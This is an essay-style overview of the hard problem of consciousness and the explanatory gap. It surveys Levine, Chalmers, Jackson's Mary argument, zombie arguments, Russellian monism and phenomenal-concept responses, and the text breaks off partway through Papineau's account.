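# Is the Hard Problem of Consciousness a Real Explanatory Gap or a Product of Philosophers' Failure to Make Progress?

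## What the hard problem and the explanatory gap are

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why physical processes in the brain give rise to experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) named it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. It is part of the older mind–body problem of how minds relate to bodies. It is also closely tied to the explanatory gap, a term that the philosopher Joseph Levine (1983) introduced in *Materialism and Qualia*. The gap is the apparent failure of any physical account to show why a brain state feels as it does, or why it feels like anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the gap comes from the limits of physical explanation, the limits of human understanding, or the way philosophers have learned to talk about the mind.

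### Experience, physicalism and dualism

When someone stubs a toe on the leg of a bed, an observer with the right instruments could record much of what follows. Nerves carry signals from the foot to the brain, and the person swears, rubs the toe, limps, and walks round the bed more carefully the next night. The toe also hurts. That pain, as the person feels it, is an instance of phenomenal consciousness, which most writers simply call experience. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the standard way of identifying it in 1974, when he held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. There is something it is like to have a stubbed toe, but presumably nothing it is like to be a bed.

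People also use "consciousness" to mean being awake, paying attention, being able to report one's mental states, or acting deliberately. The person with the stubbed toe is conscious in all of these ways too, so a discussion of the pain can easily turn into a discussion of the ability to report it. Chalmers complains that many theories of consciousness make this switch partway through.

Two families of views compete over what the pain is. Physicalism, often called materialism, is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains "wholly fixed" with a comparison from the philosopher David Lewis. Two pictures made of dots cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Likewise, if physicalism is true, a universe that matched ours in every physical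 respect would match it in every other respect, including the throb in the toe. Most philosophers who work on the definition now think physicalism requires somewhat more than this, because the condition would also be met if the mind were a separate thing that the physical facts made inevitable, and that would be an odd kind of physicalism.

Dualism is the view that mind and body are both real and fundamentally different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), Descartes held that a mind is a substance, meaning a thing that can exist by itself. Philosophers call this view substance dualism. Property dualists hold that a human being is a single physical thing, but that some of its properties, such as feeling pain in a toe, are wholly distinct from all of its physical properties. Most dualists who discuss the hard problem today, including Chalmers, are closer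 to property dualism than to Descartes.

Non-physicalist and physicalist views each face a difficulty, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents as a dilemma. If the pain of a stubbed toe is not physical, it is hard to see how it could make anyone rub the toe. If it is physical, physicalists have to explain why it hurts.

### Levine's argument from heat and pain

Levine took his starting point from an argument by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke compared two statements of identity:

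- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and in this literature they stand in for whatever neural process turns out to accompany pain. Kripke held that identities such as "heat is molecular motion" and "pain is C-fibre firing" could not have been false if they are true. If heat is molecular motion, no possible world contains one without the other. Yet both identities seem as though they could have been false. Kripke could explain away this impression in the case of heat, because people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that gives them the sensation of warmth. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So the impression that pain could exist without C-fibre firing remains, and Kripke concluded that pain is not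 C-fibre firing.

Levine thought the intuition was important but the conclusion too strong, because what seems possible to us depends on what we know and can conceive, and that need not settle what pain is. He asked instead why the impression goes away for heat but stays for pain. He answered that the statement about heat explains everything it should, while the statement about pain does not.

Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever produces sensations of warmth, makes mercury expand in a thermometer, makes some gases rise, and so on. Levine calls this heat's causal role and holds that our ordinary notion of heat includes nothing more. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could do each of these things, so someone who has followed the explanation has nothing further to ask about heat.

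Pain has a causal role too. It warns of damage and moves us to avoid whatever caused it. If a blow to the toe excites nerve endings, which excite C-fibres, which cause the withdrawing and limping, then physiology has explained that role, and Levine grants that this is an important part of the explanation. But the notion of pain also includes how pain feels. Nothing about C-fibre firing seems to make it fit this feeling better than some other, so identifying pain with C-fibre firing leaves the feeling as "merely a brute fact". This is the explanatory gap. Because there is no intelligible link between the firing and the feeling, we can easily imagine one without the other, which is why Kripke's impression persists.

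Levine considers the physicalist reply that physics does not explain the felt warmth of heat either. He agrees, but answers that felt warmth is itself an experience, so the example only moves the gap to a different sensation. A functionalist, who identifies pain with a state defined by its role rather than with any particular tissue, might hope to avoid the gap by not appealing to C-fibres. Levine replies that one can still ask why a state with that role feels the way pain does.

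The reply that gives Levine most trouble is that the link between C-fibres and pain may need no more explaining than the gravitational constant does. Nobody can derive the constant from more basic laws, and few people think the theory of gravity is defective for that reason. Levine answers that brute facts belong at the bottom of physics, whereas minds appear only in highly organised systems, where a physicalist should expect every phenomenon to follow intelligibly from some underlying mechanism. He admits that he has no theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, or of when it is proper to stop asking for explanations. This is a weak point in his argument, and he concedes that a physicalist can accept the identity of pain with C-fibre firing and ask nothing more.

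The gap makes it hard to tell whether a creature built differently from us feels pain. Suppose a visitor from another planet, whose nervous system runs on hydraulics, stubs its toe, howls and limps. It has no C-fibres, but certain valves (D-valves, in Levine's example) open whenever it behaves this way. Whether it is in pain depends on whether pain is C-fibre firing alone or is either C-fibre firing or the opening of D-valves, and Levine sees no possible evidence that could decide between these. If we understood which feature of C-fibre firing makes it hurt, we could check whether the visitor's valves shared that feature.

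None of this, Levine insisted in 1983, shows physicalism to be false.

### Chalmers's easy and hard problems

Chalmers approached the problem from science, by sorting what people want a theory of consciousness to explain. His easy problems include explaining how a system discriminates and reacts to stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, focuses attention and controls its behaviour, and how wakefulness differs from sleep. He calls them easy only in a relative sense, since he expects the details to take a century or two of work. They are easy because each concerns the performance of a function, and scientists know in outline how to explain a function, which is to find the mechanism that performs it.

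His model case is the gene, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* lays out the reasoning as a short deduction. By definition, the gene is the unit of hereditary transmission. Laboratory work shows that regions of DNA are the unit of hereditary transmission. Therefore genes are regions of DNA. A student who followed this and said "I see how DNA passes on hereditary information, but why is it a gene?" would have misunderstood the word "gene".

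Explaining the pain of a stubbed toe by the same deduction would require first defining pain as whatever registers damage, protects the foot and makes the person say "ouch". Chalmers denies that any definition of this kind captures how pain feels. Someone who understands how the brain registers the damage and protects the foot can still ask why it hurts, seemingly without misunderstanding anything, and the hard problem is to answer that question.

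In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003) Chalmers turned this into an explicit argument:

1. A physical account can explain structure and function but nothing beyond them.
2. Someone who has explained structure and function has not yet explained experience.
3. So experience is out of reach of any physical account.

"Structure" means arrangement in space and time, and "function" means a causal role in producing behaviour. The case for the first premise is that physics describes how things are arranged and how they change, and from such descriptions one can derive only further arrangements and changes. Chalmers therefore expects new discoveries about the brain to leave the question unanswered. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neurons firing in rhythm at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers says this rhythm might well explain how the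 brain binds the colour and shape of an object together, but one can still ask why binding should come with experience. He raises the same objection to quantum theories of consciousness.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which relies on the claim that our concept of experience is not the concept of something that performs a function. Chalmers considers this a conceptual point that further neuroscience will not affect. Those he calls type-A materialists deny the claim. They hold that once we have explained the functions, there is nothing left to explain, and the sense of a further question is a mistake. Chalmers answers that experience is what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so a theory that leaves it out has avoided the question. Neither side can settle this with an experiment on the brain, since both can accept any result.

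Levine and Chalmers differ a little in emphasis. Levine mostly asks why C-fibre firing feels the way it does, for example why the toe throbs instead of itching. Chalmers asks first why there is any feeling at all. Polger and Sufka, writing about pain, observe that the same puzzle arises for every brain process and every sensation, until it is hard to see how any brain process could go with any sensation.

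### Three claims that go by the name of a gap

The claim that there is a gap between brain and experience can mean that nobody has a physical explanation of experience now, that nobody can ever have one, or that experience is not physical. An argument for one of these claims is often treated as if it supported another.

The modest claim is that nobody can currently explain how the brain produces experience. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* puts this strongly, saying that "we lack even the beginning of an explanation." Many physicalists could accept something close to this and expect science to eventually fill the gap. Type-A physicalists would add that all we lack is the rest of the functional explanation.

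The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consciousness distinguishes two versions of the claim that nobody can ever explain consciousness physically. The weaker version is that humans will never find a physical explanation because of limits on the concepts that minds like ours can form, and the stronger is that no mind could find one because none exists. Chalmers's numbered argument, if sound, supports the stronger version. He rules out a purely physical explanation but still thinks a theory of consciousness is possible. He proposes that scientists treat experience as a basic feature of the world and look for laws connecting it to physical processes, much as nineteenth-century physicists accepted electric charge as basic when mechanics could not account for it.

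Concluding from this that experience is not physical requires a further premise, that whatever cannot be physically explained is not physical. Chalmers agrees, and describes the step as going from an epistemic gap, a gap in what we can know or explain, to an ontological gap, a gap between kinds of thing. He supports it with other arguments, about imaginary physical duplicates of us who feel nothing and about a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen red. Type-B materialists accept that the epistemic gap will never close but reject the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some physicalists even think physicalism should lead us to expect a permanent gap, because they see human thinkers as evolved physical systems with built-in limits. The same entry notes that the stronger the gap dualists assume, the more easily dualism follows, but the harder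 it is to assume that gap without already assuming dualism.

For many years Levine claimed only that there was an explanatory gap, and held that consciousness must be physical because it has physical effects. By 2019, according to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he strongly inclined to the view that experience arises from physical processes under basic laws of its own and does not consist in them. This change does not undermine his 1983 distinction, though it may suggest that it is hard to accept an explanatory gap without also inferring a metaphysical one.

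### The three views

Philosophers take three positions on the hard problem. The first, held by Chalmers, is that the gap is real and no physical account can close it, because experience is something over and above structure and function. The second is that the gap lies in human understanding, not in the world. Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that our minds cannot form the concept that would explain the link, while David Papineau (2011) attributes the impression of a gap to a stubborn intuition that dualism is true. The third is that philosophers created the problem, either by misusing words or by trusting a misleading picture of their own minds. Daniel Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, calls the division into easy and hard problems a "misdirector of attention", and Peter Hacker writes in *Is There Anything it is Like to be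 a Bat?* that the air of mystery is "the product of conceptual confusion".

Philosophers have long argued about mind and body without agreeing, and people on different sides have treated this failure as evidence for their own views. McGinn opens with the failure, calling the record "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and then gives independent reasons for thinking the answer is out of reach. In a later essay, *Epistemology of the Mind-Body Problem*, he adds that if analysing concepts could have solved the problem, someone would have solved it long ago, and that every position keeps its supporters because nothing in philosophy forces us to choose one over the others. Philip Goff, writing in Scientific American in 2023, likewise infers from decades of research with little sign of consensus that there is a difficulty in consciousness itself.

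Hacker draws the opposite conclusion from the record. In an interview passage reproduced in USU Philosophy's *The "hard" problem of consciousness* (2010), he says that scientists can fill libraries with established facts, whereas a philosopher who had to produce a handbook of established truths would have nothing to show. The blog post quotes this remark under the question of whether the hard problem is a muddle, but Hacker's point covers all of philosophy, which he does not regard as a search for knowledge about the world. The remark alone counts no more against the hard problem than against any other philosophical question, so his charge of confusion has to rest on his analysis of phrases such as "what it is like".

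## The view that no physical account can close the gap

A gap in explanation might come from ignorance or from the way people form concepts. To show that the gap is in the world itself, a philosopher has to show that someone who knew every physical fact and reasoned perfectly would still be unable to deduce some fact about experience. The case rests mostly on two thought experiments, one by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson and the other by Chalmers.

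### Jackson's knowledge argument

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, addresses readers who do not find it obvious that a physical description leaves out the smell of a rose. Jackson imagines a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and, after someone blindfolds him and shuffles them, sorts them into the same two groups again. Fred explains that he sees two colours where everyone else sees red, and that they differ as much as yellow does from blue. Physiologists confirm that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths that ours does not distinguish. Jackson argues that we could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons could then give the rest of us a visual system like Fred's, we would expect to find out. Jackson concludes that there must have been something about Fred that we did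 not know.

Jackson makes the same point about ordinary colours by imagining Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and, we suppose, has all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this leads the lungs and vocal cords to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson thinks it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees a tomato.

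The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry on the argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) gives a version that separates the steps:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
3. When she leaves, she gains some knowledge about human colour vision that she did not have before.
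4. So there are facts about human colour vision that she did not know.
5. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

Physical knowledge here includes not only physics but also the workings of receptors and neurons, the causes and effects of every process in the visual system, and the results of any psychological experiment that can be reported without describing how things look. Some critics object that a lifetime without colour might leave Mary unable to see it. A defender can change the story so that Mary is born without colour vision and a surgeon later gives it to her. The psychologist Knut Nordby, a specialist in colour vision who saw no colours at all, came close to Mary's situation before the surgery.

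The English philosopher C. D. Broad made this kind of argument before Jackson, in 1925. He held that an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill, who could perceive the structure of atoms, could not predict how ammonia smells. A physicalist could simply deny this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out, Jackson's example of Mary makes the denial harder, because anyone who holds that she knew all along what red looks like has to explain why she seems to learn it when she first sees red.

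Dennett accepts that burden. He thinks we fail to appreciate how much Mary knows. Suppose someone tries to trick her by greeting her with a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, find it in the state that other people's brains are in when they see blue, and spot the trick. One can reply that she would still have learned at that moment what blue looks like. Dennett also makes the stronger claim that she could have worked out in her room how blue would look. The most common response is disbelief, which is a weak argument against someone who thinks we trust our intuitions too much. But Dennett has not shown how she would deduce it.

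The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains knowledge but deny that she learns any fact. On their ability hypothesis, she becomes able to imagine, remember and recognise experiences of red. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability by learning to ride one, without discovering a truth that the books omitted. Lewis argued that these abilities account for everything that changes when Mary leaves, and that a physicalist should prefer this account because the alternative, a special kind of information that only experience can supply, is incompatible with physicalism.

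Earl Conee objects with the case of Martha, who is very good at picturing shades she has never seen. She has seen burgundy and fire red, and someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between them. She can now imagine cherry red, but she does not know what it looks like until she does so, which means that knowing what it looks like cannot just be that ability. Martine Nida-Rümelin describes Marianna, who has also grown up without colour and then sees coloured chairs, tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no pictures of the sky. She now knows, in a sense, what it is like to see red, blue, green and yellow, but she can still wonder which of four coloured slides matches the way the sky looks to other people. She may guess wrong, and she finds out when she finally sees the sky. One can only guess wrong about a matter of fact, so it is hard to hold that Mary, who takes both steps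 at once, gains nothing but abilities.

Most physicalists who reject the ability hypothesis say that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. Similarly, if John has forgotten that he is John, he may know that John is in Amsterdam and still learn something when he realises that he himself is there. On this view, "seeing red is a certain brain process" is like "water is H2O", which is true even though nobody could have discovered it just by thinking about the two terms.

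Jackson argued in a 1995 postscript that the comparison with water does not help physicalists. One cannot deduce that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H2O does alone. But one can deduce it by adding another truth from the physical story, that H2O is the clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and that people call "water". A rich enough story about H2O therefore yields the truths about water. If physicalism is true, the physical story Mary knows is as rich as it could be, so she ought to be able to deduce what red looks like without leaving her room.

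### Why Jackson changed his mind

By the time he published that postscript, Jackson had concluded that something must be wrong with his argument. In 1982 he had accepted epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. When Mary sees the tomato, she comes to believe that she has learned something, and says so. If the look of red has no physical effects, it plays no part in causing her to say this. Jackson came to think that if epiphenomenalism were true, nobody could know about their own qualia.

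In *Mind and Illusion* (2003), Jackson wrote that he had "capitulated" to the majority of philosophers, who side with science when it clashes with intuition. He had been confident for some time that the arguments against physicalism went wrong somewhere, he added, and the question was where. His retraction is therefore good evidence that the anti-physicalist conclusion is hard to accept, but weaker evidence of a flaw in the story about Mary, since he was sure there was a flaw before he could identify it.

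Jackson traced the flaw to a mistaken picture of experience. On his current view, representationalism, to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way, and "what it is like" is how the experience represents things. In *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (Sobrado, 2025), he illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. Someone describing what it is like to see them mentions a difference in length, but the experience only represents the lines as unequal. In the same way, Jackson holds, there is no special redness in Mary's experience of the tomato for physics to leave out. When she leaves the room, she gains a capacity to recognise how her own experiences represent things, much as one can recognise a familiar face without being told that one has seen it before. Jackson therefore came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow.

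Jackson told Sobrado that representationalism dissolves the explanatory gap. On his account, colour experiences represent surfaces as having places in a space of hue, saturation and brightness, which is why pink can only look as if it lies between red and white. He thinks it is no surprise that we sense a gap, because the physical similarities behind those places are so hard to see in a graph of reflected light. This is an attractive account of how colours relate to one another. When Sobrado pressed him on whether an experience remains to be explained, Jackson answered that there is something it is like to see yellow, but that it consists in representing a thing as yellow and recognising that one does so. Chalmers would ask why that recognition should feel like anything. Jackson has changed sides in the dispute about whether functions are all that need explaining, but people who hold his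 former view can still use his original argument. Torin Alter, who defended that argument in a 2023 book, thinks a version of it can survive even if representationalism is accepted.

### Chalmers's zombie argument

A zombie, in this literature, is an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. It stubs its toe, swears, limps and complains about the pain, and feels nothing. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, asks whether the idea is coherent and what would follow if it were. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about our universe, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain. In slightly simplified form, his argument is:

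1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, some possible world fits the description "P is true and Q is false".
3. If some possible world fits it, then either that world really has our physics without our experience, or experience depends on an inner nature of matter that physics does not describe.
4. If a possible world really has our physics without our experience, physicalism is false.
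5. So either physicalism is false, or experience depends on such an inner nature.

Step 4 is the safest. Kripke imagined God creating the world by fixing all the physical facts. If a zombie world is possible, God then had to do something more to give us experience, whereas a physicalist has to say that fixing the physical facts was enough. A few physicalists have suggested that a zombie world might contain some non-physical thing that stops brains from producing experience, in which case its possibility would not refute physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* points out that this reply fails for anyone who says that pain is a brain state, because nothing could stop a thing from being itself.

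Step 1 depends on what "conceivable" means. Someone who hasn't seen the proof that pi is irrational may suppose that it is a fraction of two whole numbers, which is impossible. Chalmers therefore sets the standard at ideal conceivability, meaning that no reasoning, however good, could expose a contradiction. He argues that zombies meet this standard. Suppose a population of tiny people switch off your brain and do its work themselves, each using a mobile phone to pass on the signals that one neuron used to pass on. We can at least sensibly wonder whether the resulting system would be conscious. Chalmers sees no reason why the question should stop making sense when we replace the tiny people with neurons.

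Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them in enough detail. If they imagined everything that a zombie's brain does, he says, they would see that they had imagined a conscious being. Daniel Stoljar objects instead that we do not know all the relevant physical facts, so we cannot say what a creature that shared all of them with us would be like.

Chalmers answers both by appealing to his earlier claims that physics describes only structure and change, and that the concept of experience is not a functional one. If both claims are right, no further physical detail will reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. But then the first step of the zombie argument depends on claims that type-A physicalists already reject, so it is unlikely to convert any of them. Its value is in showing people who accept those claims how much follows from them.

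Some objections are specific to zombies, for example that we cannot form a positive picture of an absence, or that a zombie's talk about its feelings would be neither true nor false nor a lie. Chalmers points out that his argument would work without zombies, as long as we can conceive of a physical duplicate of you that for one moment sees a slightly different shade in the background of its visual field.

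### From the conceivable to the possible

Type-B physicalists reject the move from conceivable to possible in step 2. They agree that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, and "water is H2O" looks like a precedent. In 1700 nobody could have ruled out by reasoning alone that water was something other than H2O. Yet if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. Water that is not H2O would then be conceivable but impossible, and perhaps the same is true of zombies.

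Chalmers replies that people who conceive that water is not H2O are imagining a world whose lakes and rivers contain a clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition, which philosophers call XYZ. That world is possible. The only mistake is to describe it as a world where water is not H2O, because XYZ only looks and behaves like water. But if chemists found tomorrow that our own lakes had contained XYZ all along, we would be right to say "water is not H2O". Step 2 uses "fits" in this sense: a possible world fits a sentence if we ought to accept the sentence on learning that our own world is like that.

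| What we conceive of | A possible world that fits | What that world really contains |
|---|---|---|
| Water is not H2O | The lakes hold XYZ | A liquid like water that is not water |
| Heat is not the motion of molecules | Something else gives people sensations of warmth | Something that feels like heat but is not heat |
| P is true and nobody has experience | The zombie world | Either our physics without experience, or something that only behaves like our physics |

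Chalmers holds that every familiar example of something conceivable but impossible either follows this pattern or, like the supposition about the circle, is not conceivable under ideal reasoning. So if zombies are ideally conceivable, there should be some possible world that we are conceiving of, and the remaining question is whether we have described it correctly.

We might have misdescribed the imagined world in two ways. Perhaps it does contain experience and lacks only something that resembles it. Chalmers thinks this makes no sense because whatever feels like an experience is an experience, as Kripke argued about pain. Or perhaps we have misdescribed its physics. We identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses, and in another world some other property might do those things. The imagined world would then have the same structure as ours but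 consist of different stuff, and we could infer nothing from its lack of experience about brains made of our stuff. A physicalist can give this reply only by saying that experience depends on the stuff, which is the inner nature mentioned in step 3, and not just on the structure.

A type-B physicalist can reject step 2 and say that no possible world matches our conception of zombies. The link between brain states and experience would then be a strong necessity, meaning that it holds in every possible world although no reasoning could reveal it. It would also have no counterpart to XYZ. Chalmers objects that this would be unlike water, heat or any other accepted case. Jesper Kallestrup replies that the assumptions about meaning on which Chalmers's own argument relies give reason to believe in strong necessities within microphysics too, in which case the mind-body link would not be the only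 exception. He adds that what remains of Chalmers's objection counts equally against dualists.

Another objection to step 2 runs the same reasoning in reverse. Keith Frankish and others describe anti-zombies, duplicates of us whose purely physical nature is enough to make them conscious. These also seem conceivable, so if whatever is conceivable is possible, they are possible. But a zombie and an anti-zombie would be physically identical, and if the physical facts are enough to make one conscious, they are enough for the other. So zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. Chalmers's best answer is that anti-zombies are not really conceivable, which is what he should say if physics describes only structure and experience is something more. But someone with no view on that will find the two about equally easy to imagine.

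Step 2 is therefore a reasonable generalisation from cases where everyone agrees, and the dispute is about whether to extend it to consciousness, the one case where they disagree. A physicalist who does not extend it has to accept a link between brain and experience that no one could ever work out from the physical facts. This is a real disadvantage, but dualists also accept such a link, which they regard as a law of nature.

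### Dualism and the problem of mental causation

Those who take the first option in Chalmers's conclusion become dualists, and their main difficulty is explaining how a non-physical pain could make anyone rub a toe. Since the nineteenth century, many scientists have thought that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If that is right, activity in the nerves and muscles is enough to cause the rubbing without the pain.

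Epiphenomenalists hold that conscious experience has no physical effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley called human beings "conscious automata" for this reason. In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout objected that, if this were true, human bodies would have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. He thought common sense would find that incredible. Chalmers accepts a version of the point and calls it the paradox of phenomenal judgement. His zombie twin, who is physically identical to him but has no experiences, would write the same books about the mystery of consciousness for purely physical reasons. A physical explanation of why Chalmers writes them would therefore not need to mention his experiences.

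Chalmers replies that we know our experiences by direct acquaintance rather than through their effects on us, and that having an experience is itself what justifies the belief that we have it. His zombie twin makes the same claims without justification. Robert Kirk, who helped to introduce zombies into philosophy in the 1970s and later turned against them, objects that people attend to, compare and remember their experiences, and that these are all causal processes. If experiences cause nothing, he argues, such processes cannot acquaint anyone with them.

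Interactionists, following Descartes, say instead that experiences do affect the brain. This agrees with common sense, and it is compatible with the zombie argument, because a zombie could have large gaps in the causes of its behaviour where experiences would normally be. But it requires some physical events in the brain to lack sufficient physical causes, and the evidence so far appears to count against that.

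The zombie argument faces a newer difficulty. If we can conceive of creatures that behave like us but have no experience, it seems we can also conceive of creatures that behave like us but have very different experiences. An article in Scientific American describes pain-pleasure inverts, who are physically like us but feel great pleasure when stabbed, and whose pleasure makes them scream and run away. Natural selection cannot explain why we are not like that, because it acts on behaviour, which would be the same either way. Philosophers call this the problem of psychophysical harmony, or why feelings and behaviour fit together so sensibly. The article accepts the puzzle and proposes laws of nature that work towards future goals, but allows that others will see the puzzle as proof that Dennett was right to reject the division between feeling and behaviour. That reaction seems at least as reasonable.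 Most people find pain-pleasure inverts close to nonsense, and if the method that makes zombies conceivable also makes inverts conceivable, that is some reason to distrust the method.

### Russellian monism and panpsychism

The other option in Chalmers's conclusion is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, who argued in the 1920s that physics describes how things relate to one another but not what they are in themselves. Physicists can say how strongly an electron repels other electrons, but not what it is about the electron that does the repelling. Russellian monists propose that it is experience, or something from which experience arises. On this view, zombies could duplicate our structure but not our matter in full.

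This view is attractive because it allows mental causation without contradicting physics. If experience belongs to the inner nature of physical causes, it is not an extra cause that competes with them. Whether the view counts as physicalism is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers allows that it might, but thinks many physicalists will reject it.

On the panpsychist version, the fundamental constituents of matter have very simple experiences. The main objection, known as the combination problem, is that it is hard to see how the tiny experiences of the enormous number of particles in a brain could add up to one person's pain in the toe. William James raised the difficulty against an earlier form of the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined giving each of twelve people one word of a sentence and having each think hard about that word. There would be no thought of the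 whole sentence anywhere in the group. The problem is especially awkward for panpsychists persuaded by the zombie argument, because it seems just as easy to conceive of all the tiny experiences without the large one as to conceive of a zombie.

In a more cautious version, the inner nature of matter is only protophenomenal, which means it is not itself experience but yields experience in the right arrangement. This avoids attributing feelings to electrons. But nobody can say what protophenomenal properties are, and we seem to have to accept as a brute fact that they produce experience while other properties that could do the same physical job would not. Levine made a very similar complaint about C-fibres.

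### First-personal facts

Dualists and panpsychists both try to account for experience by adding something to the list of what the world contains. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, accept that zombies, if coherent, show ordinary scientific explanation to be incomplete, but they suspect that any such addition will miss the point. A list of properties describes the world as an outside observer would see it, whereas every experience belongs to someone. They suggest that reality may also include first-personal facts. While List is writing, he can truly say "I am seeing a beige computer screen". The fact that Christian List is seeing a beige screen holds for everyone, but on their proposal his "I" sentence expresses a further fact, which holds only from his perspective.

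This conflicts with the usual assumption that there is a single objective world whose facts all fit together. If one person's first-personal facts include "I am seeing a beige screen" and another's include "I am not", these cannot simply both be facts of the same coherent world. DeBrota and List describe three ways to resolve the conflict. Such facts might hold only relative to a subject, reality might consist of fragments that do not form a coherent whole, or each subject might have their own world. Neither physicalists nor most dualists would accept any of the three.

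The proposal also depends on a premise that most analytic philosophers deny. They think that when Christian List says "I am seeing a beige screen", he expresses the ordinary fact that Christian List is seeing one. Similarly, they think that when John realises he is in Amsterdam, he comes to know an old fact in a new way. Anyone who explains John's discovery this way will probably want to explain Mary's the same way.

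## The view that the gap lies in human understanding

Type-B physicalists and McGinn agree with Chalmers that nobody can see why the firing of C-fibres should hurt. But they think the problem lies in human understanding, and that pain is as natural a phenomenon as digestion. Type-B physicalists hold that a complete neuroscience would include every fact about pain, and would seem incomplete only because of the way we think about our own experiences. McGinn believes we really are missing a fact about the brain, one that human beings cannot grasp.

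### One state, two concepts

A neurologist who thinks about C-fibre firing uses a concept learned from anatomy and physiology. A man who has just stubbed his toe can think about *this feeling* without knowing any anatomy, but he could not think about it in the same way if he had never felt pain. Type-B physicalists call the man's concept a phenomenal concept and hold that he and the neurologist are thinking about the same kind of state. Neither concept can be worked out from the other, so nobody can deduce from the physiology that the state hurts or find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

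"Water" and "H2O" are also different concepts of one thing. But if Chalmers is right, nothing in the case of pain corresponds to the imagined liquid XYZ. Many type-B physicalists therefore appeal to something peculiar to phenomenal concepts, an approach called the phenomenal concept strategy. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) describes several versions. Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts to the concept that lets someone recognise a type of cactus on sight. That person may have read about the species in a botany book without realising it is the same one. Christopher Hill holds that we use different mental faculties to think about brains and about feelings, so our reasoning about one never connects with our reasoning about the other. John Perry compared phenomenal concepts to the concept "now". Someone could know the entire dated history of the universe and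 still not know what time it is.

Papineau's version began with an analogy to quotation. We can mention a word by putting it in quotation marks, and similarly we can think about an experience by having or imagining it and attending to it. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau concedes that this account is incomplete. After Mary has seen a rose and shut her eyes, she can truly think that she is not now having that experience, or even imagining it, which would be impossible if the thought had to contain the experience. He now compares phenomenal concepts with the concepts we form by perceiving things. Someone who notices an unfamiliar bird stores a kind of template of it, and can use the template to wonder whether the bird was a migrant after it has flown away. He still holds that we ordinarily think about an experience by having or imagining it.

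Balog (2012) argues in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that an experience is part of the concept used to think about it, at least when someone is thinking about what they feel at that moment. Any pattern of neurons could serve as the concept of water, provided it had the right connections with water. But when a man attends to the pain in his toe and thinks "this", the pain is literally a component of his thought, and that is why the thought is about pain. He therefore grasps the pain directly and vividly, without any description of what it does or what it consists of. Balog thinks this directness explains why it makes sense to suggest that pain always accompanies a brain state without being that state, when it makes no sense to suggest the same of water and H2O once we know what H2O does.

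### Why the identity keeps seeming false

Most philosophers in this debate say that we feel an explanatory gap because we cannot deduce the facts about pain from the physical facts. Papineau (2010) rejects this explanation in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*. He thinks we feel a gap because we do not believe that pain is a brain state, even when we say that we do. He writes in *The Problem of Consciousness* that physicalists like him find such identities "almost impossible to believe".

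His main evidence is that many other identities are just as hard to deduce from physics, yet puzzle nobody. No one could work out from the physical facts alone that Cary Grant was Archie Leach, because the names do not describe the man. Nineteenth-century chemists identified salt with sodium chloride because the two turned up in the same places with some of the same causes and effects. Nobody then could have derived salt's whiteness, or the way it dissolves, from atomic theory, but the chemists did not wonder why sodium chloride gives rise to salt.

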